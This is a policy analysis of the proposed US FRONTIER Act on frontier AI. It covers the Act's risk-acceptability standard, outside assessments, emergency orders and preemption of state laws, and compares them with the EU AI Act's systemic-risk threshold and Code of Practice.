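An IVO would have to judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. None of the three state laws has an acceptability standard like this. The standard sets no fixed limit on risk, so a more useful model may be more dangerous and still pass.

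The natural way to apply the standard is to multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the harm it would do, then compare the result with the benefits. Suppose a model would bring its users $20 billion in benefits over a year. The main danger, even with safeguards, is that it might help someone cause a pandemic that kills a million people. If the assessors value each life at $10 million, the pandemic would do $10 trillion in harm. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

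| | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the pandemic in a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 250 |
| Expected harm | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| Anticipated benefits | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Verdict | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

The verdict changes at a probability of 1 in 500, and two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether the same test shows a chance above or below that. One might put it below because volunteers who used the model still failed at important laboratory steps. The other might put it above because the volunteers had only a few weeks to practise, while a determined group could take years.

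If the risk stays constant, the chance of ten years without a pandemic from this model is about 99% by A's estimate and about 96% by B's. A decade without a pandemic would therefore do little to show which assessor was right, and a developer free to choose between them would have an obvious reason to hire A.

The bill also doesn't specify which benefits count. If an older, safer model already provided $18 billion of the $20 billion, the new model would add only $2 billion, and even A would have to fail the new model. But a model with $200 billion in benefits could pass even with a 1-in-100 yearly chance of killing a million people. Many people would reject that trade-off, especially if the benefits went mostly to customers while everyone bore the risk.

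The standard also doesn't clearly require a developer to add a cheap safeguard. Suppose a $50 million filter would halve the risk that A estimated, preventing $5 billion in expected harm. Because the model's benefits already outweigh its risk, A could approve it without the filter. A reasonable-care standard would probably not allow that.

An IVO might read the definition more strictly by emphasising the word "ensure". If A estimated the probability of harm at between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200, the expected harm would be between $2 billion and $50 billion. A could not then be sure that the benefits outweighed the risk and might demand more safeguards. The Under Secretary could require this stricter reading in the minimum rules for assessments, along with common methods for valuing lives and counting benefits. Such rules would reduce the disagreement, but assessors would still have to estimate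 the probability.

### What would follow from an adverse assessment

At least every six months, an IVO would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it was carrying out any recommended corrections, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether those steps were adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the report. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to issue a supplemental report within a week.

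The bill does not clearly require the developer to fix the problem. Bullock criticised the June draft because a developer that hired an auditor and gave it access might not have to do anything meaningful about the auditor's findings. The July version is more detailed but does not fully address this criticism. It lists penalties for failing to hire an IVO, refusing access, failing to provide a response or misleading the Under Secretary, but none for rejecting the IVO's recommendations.

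Two readings of the bill might solve this problem. The Under Secretary must make rules on the "circumstances mandating corrective action" and might use them to bind developers, although the phrase appears in a part of the bill about licensing IVOs. A court might also read the duty to describe steps taken "to implement" the recommendations as a duty to implement them. Neither reading is secure, and it would be much better for Congress to settle the question in one plain sentence.

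The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check a disputed finding. In the pandemic example, B might then find against the model after A had approved it. The bill does not specify which assessment would prevail, so the developer could apparently keep the model on the market unless the commerce secretary issued an emergency order. But the adverse report would be published, which might worry customers and help anyone who later sued.

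These assessments could also start late. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO one year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for clients. The Under Secretary must write the licensing rules within 180 days, but the bill sets no deadline for issuing the first licence, so the duty would never begin if no organisation qualified.

### How an emergency order would work

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not have to agree with them. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours.

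The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Under a literal reading, the secretary would have to show only that the risk of a disaster existed now, not that a disaster was close, and would not have to weigh the model's benefits. The model that Assessor A approved might therefore meet the bill's acceptability standard and still qualify for an emergency order. A court could avoid this result by giving "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but Congress could prevent the dispute by defining how likely and how near the harm must be.

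An order would begin as a provisional one. Suppose the secretary served one on March 1.

1. The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step by explaining in writing that the danger was too urgent.
2. The developer would have until March 11 to request a hearing. If it applied on the last day, the secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide by April 10. The secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order, but could also choose the hearing officer.
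3. The provisional order would lapse on April 15, after 45 days, unless the secretary had replaced it with a final order. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis.
4. A final order issued on April 15 would lapse on July 14, after 90 days. The secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

The secretary would have to lift the order earlier if the developer met its conditions or the danger passed. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained substantially on that model's outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by distilling the model into a smaller one.

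Courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except to hear constitutional claims. After that, the developer could sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and the order would normally stay in force during the case. The court could overturn the order if it was unlawful or "arbitrary" and "capricious", a test mainly of whether the secretary's reasoning was sound. In the pandemic example, a judge might well uphold an order based on B's estimate, even if the judge thought A's more convincing.

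Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. A person who did so wilfully could also face a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison.

### The only federal route

Any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through these procedures. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. Congress would receive a copy of each emergency order within three days, and the secretary would have to publish final orders, redacted where necessary.

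This clause seems to respond to the export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June. Bullock argued that the government had relied on improvised and legally questionable powers and given the company no due process, and that Congress should provide a proper procedure. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) criticized the White House's secret testing framework on similar grounds, contrasting official discretion with a process that has published thresholds, time limits and accountability. The emergency orders would have time limits and some accountability, but the bill does not require the secretary to publish a threshold for issuing them.

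The clause probably would not have prevented the June controls. It applies only when an imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the government's reason. Officials could have argued that they were worried about foreign access to a useful hacking tool rather than a single incident causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The clause would also do little about informal pressure. If officials asked a developer to limit a release, as they apparently did with GPT-5.6, declaring the request unenforceable would have no effect because such requests are already unenforceable.

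The exclusivity clause would also not protect models below the compute threshold. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 operations, the secretary could no longer use an emergency order against a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, but officials could again improvise measures against it because the clause would no longer protect it.

Other proposals give the emergency power to different bodies. Baker Botts writes that under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A bipartisan House bill introduced the same day as the FRONTIER Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

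Anthropic would benefit from a rule that makes it harder to suspend its models, but its approach has advantages. Under the FRONTIER Act, a secretary could keep a politically favoured company's rival off the market for 45 days before a court could consider most objections. The best argument for this power is that a model helping attackers disable hospitals may do most of its damage within hours. But judges can issue temporary orders within a day when the need is urgent. A better compromise might let the secretary act alone for a few days and then require a judge's approval.

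### Doubts about the Commerce Department

The FRONTIER Act would give all of the new federal powers to the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would choose the Under Secretary and personally decide on emergency orders. Bullock, who called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", had warned when commenting on the June draft that Lutnick was generally sceptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock still thought it worth creating the legal powers early, because a later administration, or this one after a serious scare, may want to use them. That is a good reason to pass a federal law, but a weaker reason to rely on the Commerce Department alone.

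The department would also depend heavily on what developers and IVOs told it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill would let anyone, including an employee, confidentially report a critical safety incident such as the theft of a model. But it has no similar channel for reporting that a company had misled its IVO, and it does not protect employees from being fired for speaking up.

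### The November revision

Trahan has been rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would widen the incident reporting rules and require disclosures and audits about recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to develop their own successors with minimal human input. The July text already covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models but does not single out recursive self-improvement. A specific audit could be valuable because a developer might let its models take over much of its research long before it released the results.

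Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that, according to a summary Trahan issued on November 19, the bill would also let more protective state laws stand. Neither account mentions a change to the acceptability standard, the emergency powers or the rule that coverage thresholds can only rise.

Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so she would probably have to reintroduce her version in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses. President Trump could still veto it.

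## The FRONTIER Act: whether stricter state rules would survive

The FRONTIER Act would create federal duties and also limit state law. As introduced in July 2026, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois deal mostly with those subjects, so the bill would largely act as a ceiling on them. In November, Representative Trahan proposed turning it into a floor that states could exceed, but she has not released the text.

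### How the proposals narrowed

In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It would have suspended rules on software that screens job applicants as well as rules on bioweapons risks. Negotiators tried shortening it to five years, but on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

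The moratorium included no federal rules to replace the state ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, points out that Congress has typically replaced the state laws it preempts with a federal rule. The lack of one also raised a constitutional question. Hung (2026) examines the moratorium under the anti-commandeering doctrine, which bars Congress from giving orders to state governments. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a federal law can preempt state law only if it regulates private parties. A moratorium might pass that test by giving developers a right to be free of state rules, but a bill that also imposes federal duties on them would pass it more easily.

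Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, through the annual defence bill. LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that a new moratorium would need to come with substantive federal policy to have a realistic chance of passing. The Great American AI Act, the draft that Trahan and Representative Obernolte released in June 2026, combined the two. For three years it would have preempted any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defined development to include a developer's decision, before release, on whether a model met the applicable safety or capability thresholds. A state law that set its own threshold for release would have been an obvious candidate for preemption.

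Bullock expected courts to consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from pigs slaughtered in ways the state considered inhumane. Federal law barred states from adding to its rules on how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court found that the sales ban in effect regulated those operations. By the same reasoning, the draft might have preempted a state rule on how chatbots talk to children if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock also expected the draft to preempt a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

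DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the tech industry would "weaponize" the clause in court, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The July bill replaced the general rule on development with the three subjects. The change satisfied Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the draft and now backs the bill, according to Lori Trahan's office. But the bill also dropped the three-year limit, so its narrower preemption would be permanent.

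### Which state rules section 9 covers

The preemption clause is in section 9 of the text from the US House of Representatives. It defines the three subjects in detail:

- **Transparency** means disclosing how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and the results, methods, benchmarks or "thresholds" of its tests for that risk. It also includes related facts about a model's capabilities and training.
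- **Auditing** means any outside assessment of a developer's work on catastrophic risk. It includes any registration or approval that a state requires in connection with a model's release.
- **Incident reporting** means telling a government about safety or security incidents, such as the theft of model weights or loss of control of a model.

A state therefore could not newly require OpenAI to publish the level of hacking ability at which it adds safeguards. It is less clear whether a state could set such a level itself. If California banned the release of any model able to find and exploit zero-days without human help, the ban would not require any disclosure, audit or report, so on a literal reading it would fall outside all three subjects.

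A developer would contest that reading. Another part of section 9 lets states regulate how businesses use AI, but only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers over a model's "development, training, evaluation, or release". A court might infer that Congress wanted to displace state release rules too. It might also find that a ban obstructed the federal standard, which allows a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The literal reading still seems better, because section 9 lists its subjects carefully and omits release bans. But California would have trouble enforcing its ban, because it could not require the test results or outside assessments that would show whether a model had crossed the threshold.

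Parts of section 9 may also be too broad. Americans for Responsible Innovation worries that courts could apply them to laws on harm to patients and consumers. The concern has some basis in the text, because the definition of incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without requiring that they be catastrophic. If a state required developers of diagnostic software to report serious misdiagnoses, a developer could argue that the Act preempts the requirement.

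### Whether "new" spares existing laws

Section 9 applies to state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, but the bill does not define "new". A court could read it to mean obligations created after the Act passed. SB 53 would then survive, but New York's DIGIT office could not add reporting duties. Illinois's audit duty would be harder to classify, because the state enacted it in 2026 but it does not begin until 2028.

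"New" might instead mean additional to the federal duties. New York could then keep its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which matches the bill's, but California could not require a framework from a company that federal law exempts. The Supreme Court has read the federal medical device statute similarly, allowing states to enforce duties that parallel the federal ones. That statute is clearer, though, because it expressly bars requirements "in addition to" federal ones.

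The sponsors seem to have meant something broader than either of these. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as "aimed at" laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The text gives this reading some support, because it bars states from "adopt[ing] or enforc[ing]" the forbidden laws, and a ban on enforcement makes most sense if some of those laws already exist. But many judges give little weight to a sponsor's summary, and the sponsors' reading makes the word "new" almost redundant. A developer that stopped complying with SB 53 on the day the Act passed would be taking a considerable risk. Congress could remove the doubt by deleting "new" or by naming the laws it wants to preempt.

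### A ceiling that covers developers of any size

The FRONTIER Act's federal duties begin at 10^26 operations, but its preemption of state law has no compute minimum. In section 9, a developer is anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, unless they only deploy it. A start-up that trained a small biology model with 10^23 operations would have no duties under the Act, but no state could newly require it to disclose its tests for bioweapons risk.

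The gap could widen in two ways. Better training methods could let developers build dangerous models with less than 10^26 operations, and neither the federal duties nor new state rules on the three subjects would apply to those developers. The Under Secretary could also raise the federal threshold, which would release some developers from the federal duties while section 9 continued to protect them from new state rules on those subjects.

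Some supporters of the bill would probably see this as an advantage. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Lori Trahan's office, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the bill for focusing on a handful of companies and leaving the rest of the industry alone. That is a good reason to exempt small developers from audits and lengthy safety plans, but a weaker reason to stop states from responding if a small model turns out to be dangerous.

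The definition could also cover companies that few people think of as AI developers. A hospital that trained its own model to read X-rays would be both a developer and a deployer, so the exception for companies that only deploy models would not apply. The hospital would also be free of new state duties on the three subjects.

### What states could still do

Section 9 has a savings clause that preserves four kinds of state law: generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, laws on deployers and users, laws protecting minors, and rules on what AI a state government buys or uses. In Utah's defeated HB 286, for example, Section 9 would have barred the requirement for public plans to manage catastrophic risk and the 15-day deadline for incident reports. It would have allowed the requirement for child protection plans, which applied to chatbots with at least a million monthly users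 that minors could foreseeably reach.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack would probably survive too, because it relies on general laws about nuisance and unfair competition. But Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, found no case that does much to clarify what "generally applicable" would mean in AI law, and Just Security warns that courts may interpret the phrase in ways Congress did not expect. OpenAI might argue that a court order setting standards for its test environments would target an AI developer, even if the underlying law applied to everyone.

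The exception for government purchasing could give states unexpected influence. California could refuse to buy AI from any company that did not publish a framework and hire an auditor. A developer that declined could still sell to everyone else in the state, but one that wanted state contracts would have to meet California's standard.

State attorneys general could also opt in to help enforce the federal rules. They would then receive incident reports and IVO assessments, and could sue developers for federal penalties. This would give California some power it now lacks, such as the power to penalise a developer that failed to report a theft of model weights that hurt nobody.

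State attorneys general could not choose the standard, however. If a developer followed a framework with lenient thresholds, California could not sue to impose stricter ones. The federal attorney general could also take over a dispute by suing over the same violation, which would block or pause the state's case. The state's case could resume only if the federal case was dismissed without a binding resolution on the merits. A federal settlement for a small penalty might therefore end a state's attempt to win a larger one.

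### The gap before federal duties begin

If section 9 displaced existing state laws, it would do so as soon as the Act passed, but most of the federal duties would begin later. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, California would lose the power to enforce developers' frameworks that day, but developers would not have to follow a federal one until March 1, 2028. The Under Secretary would have until August 28, 2027, to set up a system for receiving incident reports. If the first IVO received its licence in January 2028, the largest developers would not have to hire one until January 2029.

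Companies would probably keep their frameworks in the meantime, since they wrote most of them before any law required them to. But a company that ignored its framework in that first year would face no penalty under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praises the bill, wants state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements are ready. That change would be easy to make, and there seems to be no good argument against it.

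A court could also strike down the federal duties and leave the preemption in place. In *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy notes that nothing in the bill makes the preemption depend on those duties. The First Amendment arguments against SB 53 would also apply to a federal framework requirement. If a court accepted them, developers might have neither a state nor a federal duty to publish a framework. An ordinary severability clause would not help, because it is meant to keep the rest of a statute in force. Congress would need to provide that section 9 lapses wherever a court strikes down the corresponding federal duty.

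### Two developers near the thresholds

The federal and state thresholds cover somewhat different companies, so a federal ceiling would remove some state duties without replacing them. For example, two developers might each have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have steady annual revenue.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $600 million | $300 million |
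| AI spending over 36 months | $0.8 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Status under California's SB 53 | Large | Not large |
| Status under the FRONTIER Act | Not large | Large |
| Must it publish and follow a framework now? | Yes | No |
| With the Act as a ceiling | No | Yes |
| With the Act as a floor | Yes, under state law | Yes, under federal law |

Developer A has enough revenue to be large under either law, but its spending is below the federal threshold of $1 billion. If section 9 displaced SB 53, Developer A would no longer have to publish or follow a framework. It would also avoid the yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028. It would still have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents.

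The Act would require Developer B to publish a framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire an auditor every year. California requires B to do none of these things, so the federal bill is stricter for B, and preempting state law would remove few requirements.

A's position depends heavily on the word "new". If it meant only obligations created after the Act passed, California could keep requiring A's framework. If A had to comply only with federal law, raising its AI spending by a quarter would make it large again. A might therefore have a reason to keep its spending just under $1 billion, although a company growing that quickly probably wouldn't limit its spending for long to avoid an audit.

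### Trahan's proposal for a floor

The revised bill would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one and preempt weaker ones "to create a federal floor", according to Trahan's November 19 summary, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Developer A would then still need a framework under California law, while B would need one under federal law. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

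SB 53 is stricter than the FRONTIER Act on some points and looser on others.

| Point of comparison | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Stricter law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Federal |
| Report on stolen weights if nobody is hurt | Not required | Required | Federal |
| Yearly outside audit of large developers | Not required | Required | Federal |
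| Framework from Developer A | Required | Not required | California |
| Protection for employees who report catastrophic risks | Yes | No | California |

If a court compared the two laws as a whole, as under the aggregate test for California's car standards, it would have to decide whether faster reports and yearly audits protect the public more than wider coverage and whistleblower protections do. If the court found SB 53 weaker overall, neither A's framework duty nor the 15-day deadline would survive, even though the framework duty was stricter than anything in federal law.

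Comparing the laws one duty at a time would be much easier. The federal 72-hour deadline would replace California's 15-day one, and A's framework duty would remain in force. But New York's 72-hour deadline matches the federal one, so it is neither more protective nor weaker, and it is unclear from the accounts of Trahan's summary what would happen to it. Some strict rules also may not protect anyone, such as a duty to publish detailed results from bioweapons tests.

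Whoever makes the comparison would have considerable power. If Congress left it to the courts, judges in different states might disagree for years, and developers would not know which rules applied until the appeals ended. The Commerce Department could decide faster, but a hostile administration could rule that every strict state law was less protective. Congress could also let each state judge its own law and allow a challenge only if the judgment was unreasonable, as it does for California's car standards. That would favour the states, perhaps too much for Republicans to accept.

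Congress could avoid the question with a savings clause that preserves every state law except where a developer cannot comply with both that law and the federal Act. Developers would follow whichever rule was stricter on each point, so no official would need to decide which law was better. Weaker state rules would remain in force, but they would do little harm beyond some duplicate paperwork.

### Whether national uniformity is worth the cost

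The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argues for one national standard and estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, and CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. Section 9 would displace only a few laws that apply to a small number of very large companies, so it could produce only a small part of any saving.

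CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made a more specific case at a panel in Washington on December 1. He cited laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Section 9 would not resolve that conflict, because the savings clause leaves age verification to the states. Schruers also worried about the cost to small businesses, which the frontier laws mostly exempt.

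A better argument for uniformity is that if California delayed a release, people in Texas would probably have to wait too, even though they had no vote on the rule. This is a serious objection to state release bans, but a much weaker one to a duty to publish a safety plan or report an accident, which does not stop anyone in Texas from using the model. Section 9 would therefore clearly preempt the state rules that burden other states least, but it is uncertain whether it would preempt the ones that burden them most.

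State legislators argue that they acted because Congress did not. Doug Fiefia, who sponsored Utah's HB 286, told the panel that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments can guide federal lawmakers. Much of the FRONTIER Act is based on state laws, which supports his point. Fiefia also accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which is close to the division in section 9. He seems to disagree with the sponsors mainly about how long states should be unable to act. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, criticising the time limit proposed in June. His objection applies more strongly to the July bill, which has no time limit.

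Bullock's main objection to the June draft was similar. He argued that the state laws of 2025 and 2026 were meant as foundations, and that preemption would block the stronger laws states might pass from 2027 to 2029 as the danger became harder to deny. He would still accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress replaces state rules on audits, transparency and incidents with robust federal rules on the same subjects. The July bill comes close to that, which partly explains why he praised it.

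The Under Secretary would need a reasonably generous reading of the bill to lower the coverage thresholds, add a whistleblower law or require a developer to accept an IVO's advice. That weakens any argument by the sponsors that the official would keep the federal rules up to date. The Carnegie Endowment recommends some initial federal steps and says Congress should revisit the boundary between federal and state power over time. An expiry date would force Congress to do so. Combining the July bill's narrower scope with the June draft's three-year limit would meet much of the industry's demand for consistency and let states act again if the federal system turned out to be weak.

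The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) would give states more room than that. Alan Butler, its president, told the December panel that Congress should match the strongest protections states have enacted and leave any direct conflicts to ordinary conflict preemption. Under that approach, a strong enough federal law would produce much of the uniformity companies want, because states would have little reason to add to it. Hung similarly favours cooperation between federal and state governments and doubts that uniformity is stabilising in itself.

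The industry would probably reply that states would add to the federal rules anyway, for political reasons, and that companies would have accepted federal audits without getting a uniform standard in return. That risk is real, but states also seem to see some value in consistency. New York rewrote its frontier law to match California's, which is partly why the three existing laws are so similar.

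### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That makes a federal ceiling on state rules much less likely. Representative Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post in November, has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. He does not oppose preemption in principle, and said in December 2025 that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard". He is now drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would set a federal floor.

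A floor would be hard to enact. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. Trump could then veto it, and his administration has spent a year trying to weaken state AI laws. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. Trump might accept a floor if another serious accident made him want its emergency powers, but industry groups would have little reason to urge him to sign.

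At the December panel, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Butler did not expect it to. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted it would be comprehensive. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in the Utah legislature's coming session, when he will be a state senator.

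## The European Union's lower compute threshold

Even if Congress displaced every state law on frontier AI, a developer that offers its models in Europe would still have to comply with the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. This presumption has no revenue threshold, so it applies to a start-up's model as much as to OpenAI's.

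The lower threshold covers many more models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that, as of May 2026, three models were above 10^26 operations and about 15 more were between the two thresholds, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank report. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers rarely publish their training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

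### A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations

Suppose an American company plans to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training would take 3 × 10^25 operations. That is below the American threshold of 10^26, so neither the three state laws nor the FRONTIER Act would cover the model, but it is three times the European threshold of 10^25. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a 30% error in such estimates. Even if the true figure were 30% lower, at 2.1 × 10^25, it would be more than twice the European threshold.

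The company must notify the Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The Commission expects developers to estimate whether it will before the main training run, because they have to reserve computing power in advance. If the company settled its training plan on January 11, 2027, it would have to notify the Commission by January 25, perhaps months before the model was finished.

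The company can argue in its notification that the model does not pose systemic risk. Its best argument would probably be that the model is too weak. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects that level to rise over time. If the leading models solved 80% of certain hard programming tasks and the company forecast 35% for its own (illustrative figures), it would have a reasonable case. But the burden of proof is on the company, and the Commission also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold. The company could not rely on its filters and monitoring to avoid the duties, because the Commission regards such safeguards as a way to fulfil them.

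The duties apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the company's argument, they end when the company hears of the decision. If the company later trained the model further and brought it close to the frontier, the acceptance could lapse and the company would have to notify the Commission again.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data. This power could help the Commission cover distilled models, because developers need not count the compute that went into the larger model from which a distilled model learns. A distilled model might therefore come close to the frontier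 with an official total of only 5 × 10^24 operations. The Commission could designate that model, whereas California would have to amend SB 53 to cover it. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer could ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

### Who sets the standard inside the EU

The European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does so through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, while the FRONTIER Act would let American officials only raise theirs.

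So far the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on local firms. Ansari cites a recommendation to move it to 10^26. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, even though dozens of models seemed likely to cross the threshold within months. The threshold was still 10^25 in late July, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it since.

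An outdated threshold probably does less harm in Europe than it would in an American law, because developers can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate models that fall below it. But each rebuttal takes up regulators' time, and dozens could distract the Commission from the most dangerous models.

France and Germany had to lobby the Commission because they could not set a different threshold themselves. Only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. The Act also applies directly in every member state and overrides conflicting national law. If France required a yearly audit of every frontier model, a developer could argue that the Act had already settled its safety duties for the whole EU. Member states keep their powers over matters outside the Act, such as national security and most criminal law.

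This is closer to the American system for nuclear reactors than to the one for car pollution, because no member state has special permission to set stricter standards, as California does. The Commission's guidelines on the Act are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What the Code of Practice leaves to developers

The Act describes the duties for systemic risk only in broad terms. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, gives developers a more detailed way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show that its own methods are adequate and can expect more requests for information. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

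The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory to write a safety framework that defines and justifies its "systemic risk acceptance criteria". The framework must sort risks into tiers, describe the safeguards each tier needs and estimate when the company's models will reach a higher tier. If the company in the example signed the Code and notified the Commission on January 25, it would have to finalize its framework by February 22 or two weeks before releasing the model, whichever came first. It would then have five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

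The company must then apply its criteria. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, calls this a "go/no-go" decision on developing, releasing or using the model. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers decide for themselves how much risk to accept, but must do so in advance so that they cannot relax their criteria when a release is due.

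The Code therefore requires developers to have a standard for acceptable risk but does not supply one. Two signatories could accept very different levels of risk, as long as each justified its choice. A signatory can also revise its criteria without the AI Office's approval, although it must record how and why it did so.

The Commission could still reject a developer's criteria. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, so the Commission might find that a company had kept to its framework but had not done enough to mitigate systemic risk. California's attorney general has no such power under SB 53. This may be the most important practical difference between the two systems, but the Commission has not yet tested its power.

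### The Commission's powers and the planned investigations

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards, and restrict or recall models. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

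Before August, the Commission relied more on companies' voluntary cooperation. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had not yet discussed giving it access to Mythos, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would use its new powers to get access to Mythos if necessary, the privacy association IAPP reports.

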